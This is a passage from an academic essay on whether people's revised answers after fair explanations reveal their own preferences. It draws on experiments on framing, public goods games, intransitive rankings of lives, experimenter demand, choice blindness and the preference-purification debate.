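Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half the participants to reflect before answering, by thinking of arguments on both sides and considering how they might respond to variants of the case or to other ways of describing it. These participants also had to wait 15 seconds after reading each case. On the first trolley case, the median response time rose from 49 to 98 seconds.

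The extra thought changed some judgements, as people in this group gave the two trolley cases the same rating 39% of the time, compared with 54% in the other group. But the effects of order and wording did not detectably shrink, although the sample was large enough to reveal fairly small reductions. These effects were also no smaller among philosophers who knew about framing effects, claimed expertise in these problems or said they already had stable opinions. Among philosophy professors who specialised in ethics, 26% rated the trolley cases equally when Switch came first and 56% did when it came second. For the remaining philosophers, the shares were 42% and 52%, though the difference between the two groups in the effect of order could be due to chance.

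This is evidence against relying on reflection or on general knowledge of bias, but it does not test a consultation, because nobody showed the participants their own answers side by side. A philosopher who follows the instruction has to think of the other wording, imagine how she would have answered it and notice that the two answers differ. An adviser who has both of her answers can show her the difference, even if she sincerely believes that the wording would not affect her.

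The adviser might then ask which general principle she accepts, but principles can shift too. Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked participants whether harming one person to help several is better or worse when done in a personal, face-to-face way. Of the philosophers who had read Drop, 32% said the personal way was better, compared with 22% of those who had read Push. In their 2012 study, the order of the cases also affected how many philosophers endorsed the Doctrine of the Double Effect (62% after one order and 46% after the other), but this effect did not appear again in 2015. A philosopher who settles a conflict by appealing to a principle may therefore be relying on a view that the cases helped to form. Nielsen and Rehbeck avoided this problem by asking about rules before showing participants any gambles.

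### Contributors who keep contributing

In a public goods game, each player decides how much of her money to put into a shared pot, which grows and pays out equally to everyone. *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games* uses a version in which each unit contributed pays 0.5 to every player, for a group total of 1.5. Suppose three players start with 10 units each. If all contribute everything, each ends with 15. If one keeps her money while the others contribute theirs, she ends with 10 + (0.5 × 20) = 20 and they end with 10 each. Each unit a player contributes costs her 1 and returns 0.5, so she earns the most by contributing nothing, whatever the others do. This makes contributing nothing her dominant strategy, although the group earns the most if everyone contributes everything.

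Tosun and Navarro-Martinez, in *Mistakes versus Preferences in Games*, used a design like Nielsen and Rehbeck's. The 450 players could let a rule decide for them, either to contribute nothing or to contribute everything. They then played ten games with different stakes, group sizes and returns. Finally, they saw an explanation of every conflict between their rules and their decisions, such as contributing after accepting the rule to contribute nothing. They could change the rule, the decision, both or neither.

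*Mistakes versus Preferences in Economic Games*, an abstract of the same research, reports that 77% of initial choices violated dominance. Players later changed only 4% of these violations to fit the rule of contributing nothing, which Tosun and Navarro-Martinez count as correcting a mistake. About 74% of all choices therefore still violated dominance. A companion experiment used the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players earns more by not cooperating, but both earn more if both cooperate than if neither does. In that game, 31% of choices violated dominance, and 21% of those violations counted as mistakes.

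Tosun and Navarro-Martinez conclude that most violations reflect preferences, but the 4% is not the share of conflicts that people repaired. The violations attributed to preference include the choices of players who declined the rule of contributing nothing and then contributed, and so had no conflict with it to reconsider. They also include the choices of players who accepted the rule, saw the conflict, and either dropped the rule or changed nothing. The figure shows that few people came to regret contributing, but not how people respond when they find that they broke a rule they had endorsed.

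Some of the remaining contributors may also have been confused. *Revisiting kindness and confusion in public goods experiments* had people play with computers, which cannot benefit from a contribution, and attributed about half of cooperation in the ordinary game to confusion. Someone who still misunderstands the game after the explanation will keep contributing, and Tosun and Navarro-Martinez's method will record this as a preference. Their comprehension checks reduce this risk, and *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games* concludes that confusion cannot explain the pattern of contributions.

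A player who fully understands the game may still contribute because she wants the others to earn more. She has not contradicted herself, because contributing nothing is best only for someone who cares solely about her own earnings. Nielsen and Rehbeck's dominance questions were different, because only the player's own winnings were at stake and one gamble was better in that respect. An adviser who called the contributor's decision a mistake would be criticising her values, and would first need to know whether she had ever accepted the rule of contributing nothing.

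### A circle that some philosophers accept

A generous player can keep her decision without giving up consistency. Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin defend something more radical. They think that a person can reasonably judge one life better than a second, the second better than a third, and so on, but the last better than the first. Nebel (2018), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than*, gives a version of their example in which the pain becomes slightly milder at each step but lasts twice as long:

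- **Life A:** one year of excruciating agony
- **Life B:** two years of slightly less intense pain
- **Life C:** four years of pain slightly less intense than in B
- **Life Z**, after 25 steps: about 34 million years of mild pain, such as the discomfort of a hangnail

All the lives are equally long and otherwise neutral. To many people, each life seems worse than the one before it, because doubling the length of a pain matters more than making it slightly milder. Yet Z seems better than A, because a hangnail, however long it lasts, seems preferable to a year of torture. These judgements violate transitivity.

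Ken Binmore and Alex Voorhoeve objected that the steps might never reach the hangnail. Suppose mild discomfort has intensity *y*, and the pains have intensities *y* + *x*/2, *y* + *x*/3, *y* + *x*/4 and so on. Each pain is milder than the last, but none falls to *y*. Carlson answers in *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox* that the objection works only if the steps keep shrinking. If the intensity falls by the same amount each time, the sequence must eventually reach *y*. For example, 25 steps of 4 units reduce the intensity from 101 to 1. Carlson also doubts that people can distinguish infinitely many levels of pain.

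Temkin explains the circle with his Essentially Comparative View, on which the value of a life can depend partly on what it is compared with. If, as is usually assumed, each life had a fixed value that depended only on what happened in it, the lives could be ranked from best to worst and no circle could arise. The pains in A and B are almost equally intense, so their difference in length determines which life is better. The pains in A and Z differ so much in intensity that length no longer matters. Rachels (1998) credits Temkin with explaining how principles of this kind threaten transitivity, including principles on which a difference of degree can become a difference in kind.

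In a passage that Carlson quotes, Temkin says that even if someone found fault with his general claims, he would still find it compelling that some sequence of this kind exists, and he could not believe that the life with torture was better than the life with a hangnail.

### Nebel's reply

Nebel argues that these judgements lead to something worse than a violation of transitivity. He adds the same three years of ecstasy to every life in the sequence and supposes this is just enough to make A neutral overall. Anyone who thinks three years is too much or too little can change the number.

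Each life still seems worse than the one before it. Life D, which contains eight years of terrible pain, is surely bad overall. Under what Nebel calls the badness principle, anything worse than something bad is also bad. E is worse than D, so E is bad, and the same reasoning applies to each later life down to Z. But A seems worse than Z, so A must be bad too, although Nebel chose the amount of ecstasy so that it would not be.

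The argument does not depend on transitivity, so Temkin cannot answer it by rejecting transitivity. He would have to say that a life that is not bad can be worse than a bad one, or stop calling lives good or bad. Nebel finds both options much harder to believe than that one of the original judgements is wrong.

He is not certain which one, however. He tentatively compares the sequence to the puzzle of the heap, in which removing one grain of sand never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, but removing enough grains does. Perhaps one of the small steps is not a change for the worse, although each looks like one. *Heuristics and biases in a purported counter-example* offers the psychological explanation that people compare options partly by how similar they are. Someone comparing A with B may ignore the small difference in intensity and look only at the length.

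An adviser could use this explanation to make a person doubt the small steps, which would let her keep Z above A. He could instead point out that nobody can imagine 34 million years of discomfort, which would make her doubt the final comparison and perhaps rank A above Z. Both remarks are fair, and a person who accepts transitivity still has to decide between them.

### Why a consultation has to allow for a refusal

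Temkin has written about this conflict since the 1980s and knows the axiom, the circle and many of the objections, so a lack of explanation is probably not why he still accepts the circle. His persistence does not make him right, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman's results give reason not to treat expertise as proof that a judgement is stable.

Bayle and colleagues confirmed that people tend to repair circular choices between gambles, so an adviser may reasonably expect most clients to do the same. But he would be wrong to count clients as informed only if they make this repair. He would then have to classify Temkin as someone who had not yet understood, and the claim that informed people restore consistency would be true by definition, so no experiment could count against it.

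Someone who keeps her circular ranking may still have firm preferences between particular lives. If she could choose only between A and Z, a friend would know to give her Z. If all 26 lives were available, the friend would not know which to choose, because whichever he picked, she would think another one better. She differs from someone who cannot decide between A and Z, and an experimenter who recorded both as "inconsistent" would lose her preference for Z over A, which the friend could act on.

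## What in an explanation moves the answer

Nine of the 11 students whom Lichtenstein and Slovic's interviewer pressed changed at least one answer. In the online experiment by Bayle and colleagues, people repaired only about a fifth of their violations. The explanations differed as much as the results did:

| Study | What people saw | Wording | Heard both sides? | What they could change | What they revised |
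|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savage | His own table of 100 lottery tickets | Called his first choice an error | Argued it out alone | Either choice | One choice |
| Lichtenstein and Slovic | A spoken argument, then a money pump | Called the pattern irrational if they held out | No | Any choice or price | 9 of 11 people changed an answer |
| Chu and Chu | Trades that cost them money | No argument | No | Choices and prices | Reversals largely disappeared |
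| MacCrimmon | Two opposing written answers, then an interview | Meant to clarify | Yes | Their choices | Moved towards the axiom (no count) |
| Humphrey and Kruse | A written argument against their own choices | Neutral | No, one side each | Both choices | 53% of people who had broken the axiom then obeyed it |
| Nielsen and Rehbeck, laboratory | A rule they had accepted, beside choices that broke it | Neutral | No arguments | Rule, choices, both or neither | Changed gambles in 47% of violations, dropped the rule in 13% |
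| Bayle and colleagues | The same, for one rule | Neutral | No arguments | Rule, choices, both or neither | Repaired 21% of violations on average |
| Herweg and colleagues | A "choice assistant", beside all the choices that tested it | Neutral, no mention of a conflict | No arguments | Assistant, choices, both or neither | 19% of violations were mistakes, 44% intentional |
| Benjamin and colleagues | Two of their own answers side by side | Neutral, except for a "but" | No arguments | Either answer, both or neither | Made the answers match in 46% of conflicts |
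| Kuzmics and colleagues | One or two videos about the same bets | Neutral | Some groups | Nothing (they bet once, afterwards) | 26% took the real coin bet with no video, 67% after the ball-first one |

The last column can't be used to rank the explanations, because some rows count people and others count violations, and the tasks range from casino-style bets to pensions. Results can also differ widely when the explanation is nearly the same. When Bayle and colleagues repeated Nielsen and Rehbeck's test with new gambles and participants, the participants repaired 21% of violations, compared with 71% in the original test by the same measure.

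To learn what an explanation does, an experimenter has to vary it while keeping the task the same. Of the studies in the table, only those by Herweg and colleagues and by Kuzmics and colleagues did this, by varying the display and the commentary. Nobody varied the tone by itself, so we don't know how many of the nine students gave way because the interviewer called them irrational.

### Looking again, comparing and being told

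In a consultation, a person looks at her answers again, sees two of them side by side and learns that they conflict. Grgić-Hlača, Ali and colleagues (2024), in *(De)Noise*, separated these steps in an experiment on estimates of house prices. They asked 643 people online to estimate the prices of 30 New York apartments, and then to review their estimates in one of five ways, assigned at random:

| How people reviewed their estimates | Share of the estimates they reviewed that they changed |
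|---|---|
| One at a time | 29% |
| One at a time, beside a computer's estimate | 67% |
| In random pairs | 44% |
| In pairs that most people would probably put in the other order | 69% |
| In pairs of the same kind, with a note about the disagreement | 74% |

The note added five percentage points, which could be due to chance. The choice of pairs mattered much more. If consultations work similarly, an adviser influences what a client changes by choosing which two of her answers to show her, even if his wording is neutral.

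People also changed many estimates for no good reason. Those who reviewed random pairs changed 44% of the estimates they saw, partly because the same apartment could come up more than once, but their average error across all 30 apartments fell by only about $400, compared with about $33,000 for those who reviewed the selected pairs. Seeing two estimates together seems to be enough to make people change one.

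The comparison with preferences is loose, because these participants disagreed with the majority rather than with themselves, and their guesses about apartment prices could be checked against the real ones. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues worried that people would reject feedback about inconsistency, as employees often reject criticism of their work, so they began with a tutorial that showed participants how far their guesses were from the real prices. Someone who has just learned that she judges apartment prices poorly has a reason to defer to others, but she has no similar reason to distrust her own taste in bets.

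### Wanting to oblige the experimenter

Some people may revise because they think the experimenter would like them to. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) estimated how large such effects could be by deliberately creating them in 11 standard tasks, with about 19,000 people online. In a task about giving money away, for example, some participants were told that the researchers expected them to give more than they normally would, and others that the researchers expected them to give less. If these hints are stronger than any that participants pick up in an ordinary experiment, the average without any hint lies between the two groups' averages.

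The gap between the groups averaged 0.13 standard deviations, and in most tasks it was not statistically significant. When the experimenters said instead that participants would "do us a favor" by going higher or lower, the gap averaged 0.6 standard deviations. For a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly, one standard deviation is 50 percentage points, so these gaps would be about 6 and 30 points.

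The neutral screens in the table were probably similar to the mild hint, or weaker. A shift of 6 points would not change Nielsen and Rehbeck's results much. Lichtenstein's interviews were closer to the request for a favour, and a shift of 30 points could account for three of the nine students who gave way.

But consultations may produce larger demand effects than ordinary experiments. De Quidt and colleagues quote a warning by Charness, Gneezy and Kuhn that these effects are probably stronger when the same person answers under more than one condition, as everyone does in a consultation. A participant who sees two of her answers next to a rule they break can also easily guess what a cooperative person would do. None of the 11 tasks showed participants their answers in this way.

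The same method would work here. An experimenter could tell half the participants that he expects most people to keep their answers, and tell the other half that he expects most people to change them. If 40% of the first group revised and 50% of the second, pressure to meet his expectations could explain only a small part of the revisions. He could also analyse the most compliant participants separately. Tsutsui and Zizzo identified such people by telling participants that "it would be nice if some of you" chose certain lotteries, which were plainly worse than others, and recording who chose them.

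### False reports of a person's own choice

A consultation usually begins with a report of what the person answered. Lichtenstein, for instance, first reminded the student that he had chosen Bet B. Experiments on choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that they were given something other than what they chose, suggest that such reports can shape later preferences.

*Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in which 40 people looked at pairs of photographs of women's faces and pointed to the one they found more attractive. For six of the pairs, the experimenter then handed them a photograph and asked why they had chosen it. In three of the six, she used a card trick to hand over the one they had rejected. Participants noticed at most a third of the swaps, even counting those who said only at the end that something had seemed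 odd. In the other cases they explained why they preferred a face they had turned down. An earlier chapter, *Preference Change through Choice* (Johansson, Hall and Chater, 2011), mentions people who said they had liked the earrings when the woman they had chosen wore none.

All the participants then chose again from the same pairs. They picked the same face as before 93% of the time when there had been no swap and 57% of the time when there had. After swaps they had not noticed, they picked their original choice 44% of the time, so most of these choices went to the face they had first rejected. Participants also rated the rejected faces higher at the end, when they saw each photograph by itself.

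The card trick removes a problem in earlier research. Psychologists had long reported that people come to like an object more after choosing it, but Chen and Risen found the same apparent effect when people rated paintings twice and chose between them only afterwards, so the choice could not have caused the change. The ratings were noisy, and the later choice helped to show the direction of the error. With the trick, the experimenter decides at random which face a participant thinks she chose, so the difference between 93% and 57% is good evidence that the false belief changed participants' later choices. The 44% is weaker evidence, because people who failed to notice a swap may have had little preference to begin with.

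An adviser who reports a client's answers correctly will not create a preference out of nothing, but he may strengthen one of her answers by asking her to explain it. If Lichtenstein had first asked the student why Bet A was worth 550 points to him, he might have grown more attached to that price and less attached to choosing B. Before mentioning the conflict, experimenters could test this by asking half the participants to justify their choice and the other half to justify their prices.

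The effect may be small for choices that matter more than a four-second look at two photographs. Still, the 2011 chapter describes other evidence that people can be consistent without having a firm preference. In studies of how much people would pay to avoid pain, they reliably paid more to avoid the worse of two pains. But the amount they paid to avoid a given pain depended on how much money they had and which other pain was on offer. Someone might pay 20p to avoid a pain and then 40p to avoid the same one a few minutes later. One interpretation is that people have little idea how to put a price on pain but try to keep their answers consistent. Such a person could also leave a consultation with perfectly consistent answers that depend on where she happened to start.

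### When a person learns something between two choices

Even if a person revises her answer because she has learned something, it is hard to conclude that her first answer was a mistake. Strack and Taubinsky (2026) show why in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, which studies experiments where people choose in advance and can later change their minds. In a well-known experiment from 1998, about half of participants chose a healthy snack a week ahead, but only 20% chose it when the snack arrived. Researchers usually take this to mean that people's preferences are inconsistent over time.

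Strack and Taubinsky show that perfectly consistent people could produce the same figures. Suppose that on the day there is an 80% chance that a person will like the unhealthy snack more, by 1 unit of utility, and a 20% chance that she will have overeaten and like the healthy one more, by 5 units. If she doesn't yet know which it will be, the average advantage of the unhealthy snack is

(0.8 × 1) − (0.2 × 5) = −0.2,

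so she should plan to eat the healthy one. Now suppose that 38% of people are in this position, while the other 62% already know how they will feel. In advance, 38% + (0.2 × 62%), or about 50%, choose the healthy snack. On the day, only the 20% who have overeaten want it. About 30% of people switch to the unhealthy snack and nobody switches the other way, yet everyone has acted sensibly on what she knew.

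The general result covers any choice between two options. It also covers options that lie along a line, such as how much of a task to do today, if each person has a favourite point and likes options less the further they are from it on either side. If the researcher can see a person's full ranking in advance, the person's later choices rule out consistent planning only if, for some pair of options, she prefers *x* in advance but would prefer *y* in every situation that could arise. If she would still prefer *x* in even one possible situation, she may have cared about that situation enough to outweigh all the others. In the snack example, the original ranking holds 20% of the time, so consistent planning requires the healthy snack's advantage on those occasions to be more than four times its disadvantage on the rest. Strack and Taubinsky know of no experiment of this kind with such a complete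 reversal.

Estimates of how inconsistent people are face the same difficulty. In one example, people plan to do half of a task in the first period but on average do only 45% of it when the time comes. Economists summarise such behaviour with a number that equals 1 for a consistent person and is lower for someone who favours the present. The same data give values from 0.15 to 8.17, depending on assumptions about how burdensome the effort is and what people learn between the two decisions. Researchers can estimate the number better if they can measure the options against something whose value isn't affected by what people learn, such as money in the distant future.

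Strack and Taubinsky mean information about the world, such as how hungry a person is. A fair explanation adds no such facts. Someone who reasoned perfectly would learn nothing from Savage's ticket table, because she would already have worked it out. Real people do learn from it, so the theorem does not strictly apply to consultations, but a similar caution does. A reader who switches to Savage's answer may have chosen sensibly the first time, given what she had noticed. Her switch shows that the explanation affected her, but not that her first choice went against a preference she already held.

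The answer also depends on which explanation a person hears. Suppose the woman with the two bets hears that people tend to overprice long shots, and her sister, who gave the same answers, hears that people tend to pay too little attention to prizes when they choose. If they end up with different rankings, neither has necessarily been misled, since each knows something the other doesn't. The obvious remedy is to give both sisters both explanations. The order in which they hear them should then make no difference. If it does, the adviser's choice of what to mention first has affected the ranking, even though the order carries no information about the bets. An experimenter could test for this by randomising the order.

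### A test with three options

We therefore learn less about idealised preferences by comparing a person's answers before and after an explanation than by comparing the answers they give after different explanations. The definition in the opening section required every fair explanation to lead to the same ranking of two bets. With more than two options, different explanations can lead to the same ranking for some pairs but not for others.

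If different fair explanations would lead a person to different revised rankings, a consultation identifies only the comparisons on which all those rankings agree.

Suppose the woman from the opening section can also have a middle bet, with a 50% chance of $16. All three bets now pay $8 on average. An explanation about overpriced long shots would lead her to rank them

safe bet > middle bet > long shot,

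while an explanation about neglected prizes would lead her to rank them

long shot > safe bet > middle bet.

The safe bet beats the middle bet in both rankings, so the consultation identifies that preference. The rankings differ on the other two pairs. A friend who wants to buy her a bet can rule out the middle one, because she prefers the safe bet to it whichever explanation she hears. He can't tell whether to buy the safe bet or the long shot, but he shouldn't treat her as indifferent between them, since after either explanation she would care which one she got.

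Adding a third explanation cannot increase the number of agreed comparisons. The agreed comparisons never form a circle as long as each *r*(*e*) is a proper ranking, but they may leave many pairs undecided.

Experimenters can't observe both rankings for one person, but by assigning explanations at random, they can bound the share of people who would give the same answer either way. Suppose a share *p* of one group and a share *q* of the other prefer the safe bet to the long shot. Then the share of people who would have the same preference after either explanation is between |*p* + *q* − 1| and 1 − |*p* − *q*|.

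In the experiment by Kuzmics and colleagues with an imaginary coin, 27% of students bet on white after the ball-first video alone and 58% did after both videos. If the groups were otherwise alike, between 15% and 69% of students would have made the same decision about white in both conditions. Taken at face value, this means an adviser who relied on choices made after the ball-first video alone would have been wrong about what at least 31% of students would choose after both. The groups were small, so these figures are rough. When two groups give similar answers, as with the columns and written lists in Bonn, the share of people who would answer the same way in both conditions could be close to 100%, but it may also be far lower.

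### Deciding which explanations are fair

The result of the test depends on which explanations count as fair. If only one does, everyone who settles on a ranking passes automatically. If every argument that anyone considers reasonable counts, very few comparisons may survive. Whoever chooses the fair explanations therefore has a good deal of influence over the consultation's results.

An adviser who sells pensions should not choose the explanations alone, since he could leave out whatever makes his products look bad. The client can't easily choose them either, because she would have to hear them all to judge them, and by then they would have influenced her. Researchers have mostly chosen the explanations themselves, with some checks. Kuzmics and colleagues had an anonymous third party read their scripts. Herweg and colleagues tried to use participants' earlier choices as the arguments for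 or against an axiom, instead of the experimenters' own framing, but they still had to decide which choices to group together and how to describe the assistant.

It might be better to let people who disagree write the explanations. A supporter of Savage and a supporter of Allais could each write the best short case for their view, check the other's for factual errors and agree on the final texts before the experimenter collects any answers. Neither could then complain that their own view had gone unheard or that the experimenter had picked the explanations to suit the results.

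Savage's supporter and Allais's supporter might not be able to agree on every text, though. Savage's supporter would want to include the ticket table, and Allais's supporter could object that it specifies which tickets win. To decide whether the table is fair, they would first have to settle part of the disagreement that the participants are supposed to judge.

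## Whether revised answers are the person's own preferences

Suppose the woman with the two bets hears the explanation about overpriced long shots, cuts her price for the long shot to $6 and still chooses the safe bet. Had she instead heard the explanation about neglected prizes, she would have kept her prices and switched to the long shot, just as sincerely. So on the definition used so far, she has no idealised preference between these bets. Someone who finds that definition too strict could reply that the answer she did give is her own.

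Her case shows what philosophers and economists disagree about. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2023) write in *Inferring Welfare from Observed Choices* that welfare economists have no agreed way to infer what is good for people from inconsistent choices, and that existing methods rest on the economists' own values. Fanciullo blames a related deadlock in *On Sense and Preference* on a failure to distinguish two senses of the word "preference".

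### What a better-informed self would want

The simplest explanation of a revised answer is that the person has found out what she wanted all along. Savage described his own reversal in similar terms, and many of the students in Benjamin and colleagues' study called their first answers mistakes.

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the philosopher Richard Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive repeated and vivid reflection on the relevant facts. He required this reflection to be free of influence from another person's prestige, evaluative language, or rewards and punishments. An interviewer who calls a student's bets irrational breaks that condition, but neutral wording on a screen comes close to meeting it.

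Peter Railton proposed in 1986 that a person's good is what he would want his actual self to want if he had full and vivid information and made no errors of reasoning. In one of Railton's examples, a traveller with an upset stomach craves milk, not knowing that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. A fully informed version of him would want him to drink clear fluids, and he would probably agree as soon as he learned the facts. Theories of this kind still have supporters, as *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* (2025) shows.

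The woman's position differs somewhat from the traveller's. He lacks a fact about milk, whereas a fair explanation gives her no new facts about the bets and can only correct an error in her reasoning. The comparison with Railton therefore works only if one of her answers contained such an error.

Sometimes a revised answer plainly does express the person's own preference. Ferreira, in *Mistakes or Reflexive Preferences?*, repeats an example from the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel. American visitors to Britain sometimes step in front of cars because they look left before crossing, although they know the traffic comes from the right. Nobody would conclude that they wanted to be hit. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* accepts a similar case, in which households choose an expensive electricity tariff when another supplier sells the same product for less. Among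 the bettors, the student who priced a long shot without thinking about the odds comes closest to these cases. If he lowers his price after someone points this out, it is reasonable to say the correction served a purpose he already had.

Bernheim and Rangel built a method around such cases. They first discard any choice a person made when something impaired her ability to take in information or act on it. They then rank one option above another only if she chooses it however the two are presented, and leave other pairs unranked. This resembles the test in the previous section, but with different presentations of the options in place of different explanations. The idea of uncovering preferences is easier to defend when it doesn't require an answer for every pair.

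Bernheim and Rangel's method does not rank the woman's two bets, because it provides no grounds for discarding either of her original answers. She did not misread anything, and her price of $9 for a bet that pays $8 on average may only mean that she enjoys the thought of winning $40.

Deciding which choices to discard is also harder than the example of the pedestrians suggests. Špecián (2019), in *The Precarious Case of the True Preferences*, discusses a list of warning signs proposed by other economists, who distrust choices that are complex, involve delay, or are made passively, with little experience or under the influence of marketing. Špecián wonders how many choices would pass if the list were applied strictly, and points out that complexity and experience come in degrees. Most participants in the experiments had little practice with complicated gambles, so applying the list strictly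 would rule out both their first answers and their revised ones.

### Rosati's and Sobel's objections

David Sobel (1994) and Connie Rosati (1995) doubt that there is a single fully informed self to consult. To judge which of two lives would be better for her, a person would need to know what living each one is like. Sobel argues that some experiences are open only to people who have not had certain others. For example, someone who has tried many ways of life can't also know first-hand what it is like to have known only one.

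Rosati adds that taking up a new way of life may change a person's character, and with it what she can appreciate. Even if one informed self could combine every perspective, she might be so unlike the actual person that her wishes would carry no authority. Špecián illustrates the same difficulty with wine. A connoisseur ranks wines differently from a novice partly because the wine tastes different to her, so she is "a different person" rather than the novice with more information. A novice who bought wine by the connoisseur's ranking might enjoy it less.

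A supporter of consultations can reply that the woman can keep two small bets in mind without becoming someone else. Consultations also do better than Railton's theory on authority, because the woman herself makes the final decision. If she doesn't see why she should accept the adviser's reasoning, she can say so and keep her answers.

A smaller version of the objection still applies if the woman hears both explanations and sides with whichever comes last. She could then reach either preference from the same information, and no further fact about the bets would settle which preference is her own. If she instead chooses the safe bet in either order, a supporter can say that she wanted it all along and that the explanation about prizes misled her only because it was incomplete.

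### Preferences that people build when asked

Many psychologists would dispute that the woman had a preference all along. Tversky and colleagues found that people weigh odds and prizes differently when choosing between bets than when pricing them. If the woman has never decided how much chance of winning she would give up for a bigger prize, she had no ranking of the bets for either question to measure.

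*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* describes a similar result with ordinary goods, from a 1990 experiment. Some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. Others were given the mug and then decided whether to sell it for the same sums. Both groups could leave with the same things, but the median value placed on the mug was $3.12 among the choosers and $7.12 among the sellers. The difference looks irrational, but we can't tell from that which figure is wrong.

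From findings like these, Slovic and Lichtenstein concluded in a 1993 article with Robin Gregory that people who measure values are more like architects, who build something defensible, than archaeologists, who uncover what is already there. In 1999 the psychologist John Payne and two colleagues proposed a "building code" for the work. Even when a person has no existing preference to uncover, an interviewer can do the work badly, for example by forgetting to mention a possible loss or stopping before the person understands the options.

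By this standard, a consultation may well improve on the earlier questions, because a good one would make the woman consider the odds and the prizes together.

A consultation can be better or worse even if the woman has no preference beforehand. One might object that a procedure can only be better if it gets closer to something, as a good thermometer gets close to the actual temperature. But people can make a decision well or badly without having a hidden answer to discover. Parents who choose a name for their child may not have wanted that name all along, but they can still choose carelessly or under pressure from a grandmother. If they choose with care, the name is as much theirs as any preference could be.

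On this defence, people can follow the same rules and still form different preferences. If the woman would form a preference for the safe bet after one explanation and the opposite preference after the other, either would be her own once she had formed it, and a friend could then act on it. Her adviser, however, could not claim to have merely found out what she wanted. He helped shape her preference, so he shares responsibility for it, which matters if he earns a commission on one of the options.

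It also seems implausible that people form every preference only when asked. The households on the expensive tariff already wanted to pay less for the same electricity before any consultation. The view fits best when a person has to trade off things she cares about and has never decided how.

### The inner rational agent

Behavioural welfare economists often try to infer what a person would have chosen without errors of reasoning, and treat that as her true preference. Critics and supporters call this preference purification. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *‘On the Econ within’*, argue that there is no general reason to expect such preferences to exist. In their view, economists who purify preferences proceed as if each person contained a perfectly consistent inner rational agent and a faulty psychological shell that interferes with its choices. Psychologists can explain why a person's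 choices vary without mentioning such an agent.

*Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, the longer article by the same three economists, makes the case with the example of Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is more prominently displayed. The article compares him with an imaginary SuperReasoner, who is just like Joe except that he has unlimited attention, memory, information and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how the fruit would benefit his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but this knowledge doesn't settle how much enjoyment is worth how much health. If his reasoning leaves that open, he can follow his inclination without making an error in reasoning. His inclination still depends on the display, so he chooses inconsistently even though he reasons perfectly.

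If a defender insisted that a rational person must rank every pair of options, SuperReasoner could comply by making up a ranking, arbitrarily if necessary. But an imaginary person's arbitrary ranking would be no guide to what Joe wants. Even Daniel Hausman, a philosopher who defends a version of purification, denies that sound reasoning requires ranking every pair.

The article treats Savage's revision in the same way. His table of lottery tickets gave him a third choice, between the sure gift and the 10-to-1 chance. His inclination there agreed with one of his earlier answers and clashed with the other, which only added to the conflict. He then let the new inclination decide because he trusted it more. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden see nothing wrong with this, but they see no reason to think it was the only correct way to resolve the conflict. They argue that it shows, at most, that someone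 who accepts the axioms can settle on consistent preferences that he is willing to live with.

They are harder on economists who correct people's answers without asking them. Suppose a doctor has to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient who once answered a survey about risky treatments, and the answers violate expected utility theory. Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker proposed in 2001 that the doctor should estimate how the patient's answers distort probabilities and then remove the distortion. In the version of prospect theory they use, each probability *p* has a decision weight *w*(*p*). A person can make the usual choices in Savage's version of the Allais problem if

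*w*(1.00) − *w*(0.99)

is sufficiently greater than

*w*(0.11) − *w*(0.10).

The step from 99% to certainty affects her more than the step from 10% to 11%. The proposed correction replaces each weight with the probability itself, which makes the two steps equal.

The critics question whether the patient made an error. He behaved as if he had false beliefs about the odds, but it doesn't follow that he had any, since anyone who has just read that an outcome has a 1% chance will give that figure if asked. The doctor may still need a consistent set of numbers, and the critics don't object to that if he describes it honestly as "regularisation". They compare it to a map of unemployment on which every jobseeker must have one home. Someone who owns two has to be assigned to one of them, but that doesn't show it is his true address.

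This criticism applies less to a consultation than to a formula, because a consultation asks the real person. If the woman's adviser says only that she now prefers the safe bet, he assumes nothing about an inner agent. He does make that assumption if he adds that she would have chosen the safe bet at the start had she reasoned correctly. On the critics' view, she had two inclinations, and each explanation strengthened one of them without correcting an error.

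### Hausman's reply and a test for it

Hausman replied that economists can identify a purified preference without an inner agent. If Joe generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges, that is enough to show that he would rather have the fruit.

Infante and colleagues answer by adding details to the story. Joe regrets the cake when he is no longer hungry and is looking at his waistline in a mirror. But if he had reached the cafeteria without enough money for the cake, he might have regretted having to eat the cheaper fruit. Hausman has to assume that Joe judges correctly at the mirror and incorrectly at the counter. Asking Joe whether his true self is the one at the mirror or the one at the counter may not help, because his answer could depend on where he is when asked.

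Joe is hypothetical, so each side can assume he has the regrets that support its argument. Researchers could check a real person's regrets. Hausman's inference would be reasonable if that person regretted the cake in nearly every situation, hungry or full, and almost never regretted the fruit, but the critics would be right about him if his regrets were evenly divided. Few of the experiments on bets collected such evidence. Benjamin and colleagues came closest by repeating their questions weeks later, and their students' final choices still often differed between sessions.

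Hausman also suggested experiments that present options without bias. Infante and colleagues answer that preference reversals show how difficult this would be, since neither choosing nor pricing is obviously the biased method.

### Being consistent without a single right answer

Some later defenders of purification have dropped the inner agent and define a person's purified preferences as those she would have if her attitudes were consistent and otherwise as close as possible to her actual ones. In the woman's case, the answer depends heavily on how closeness is measured. She could become consistent by cutting one price by a little over $2 or by reversing one choice, and it is hard to say which would change her less.

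Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, also thinks that purified preferences make more sense as preferences a person ought to have than as ones hidden inside her. She grants, for the sake of argument, that everyone ought to obey expected utility theory, and argues that this still may not settle what a particular person prefers. One of her examples concerns someone looking for a flat:

| Flat | Size | Commute | Nature |
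|---|---|---|---|
| C | Small | Medium | Close |
| D | Medium | Short | Far |
| E | Large | Long | Medium distance |

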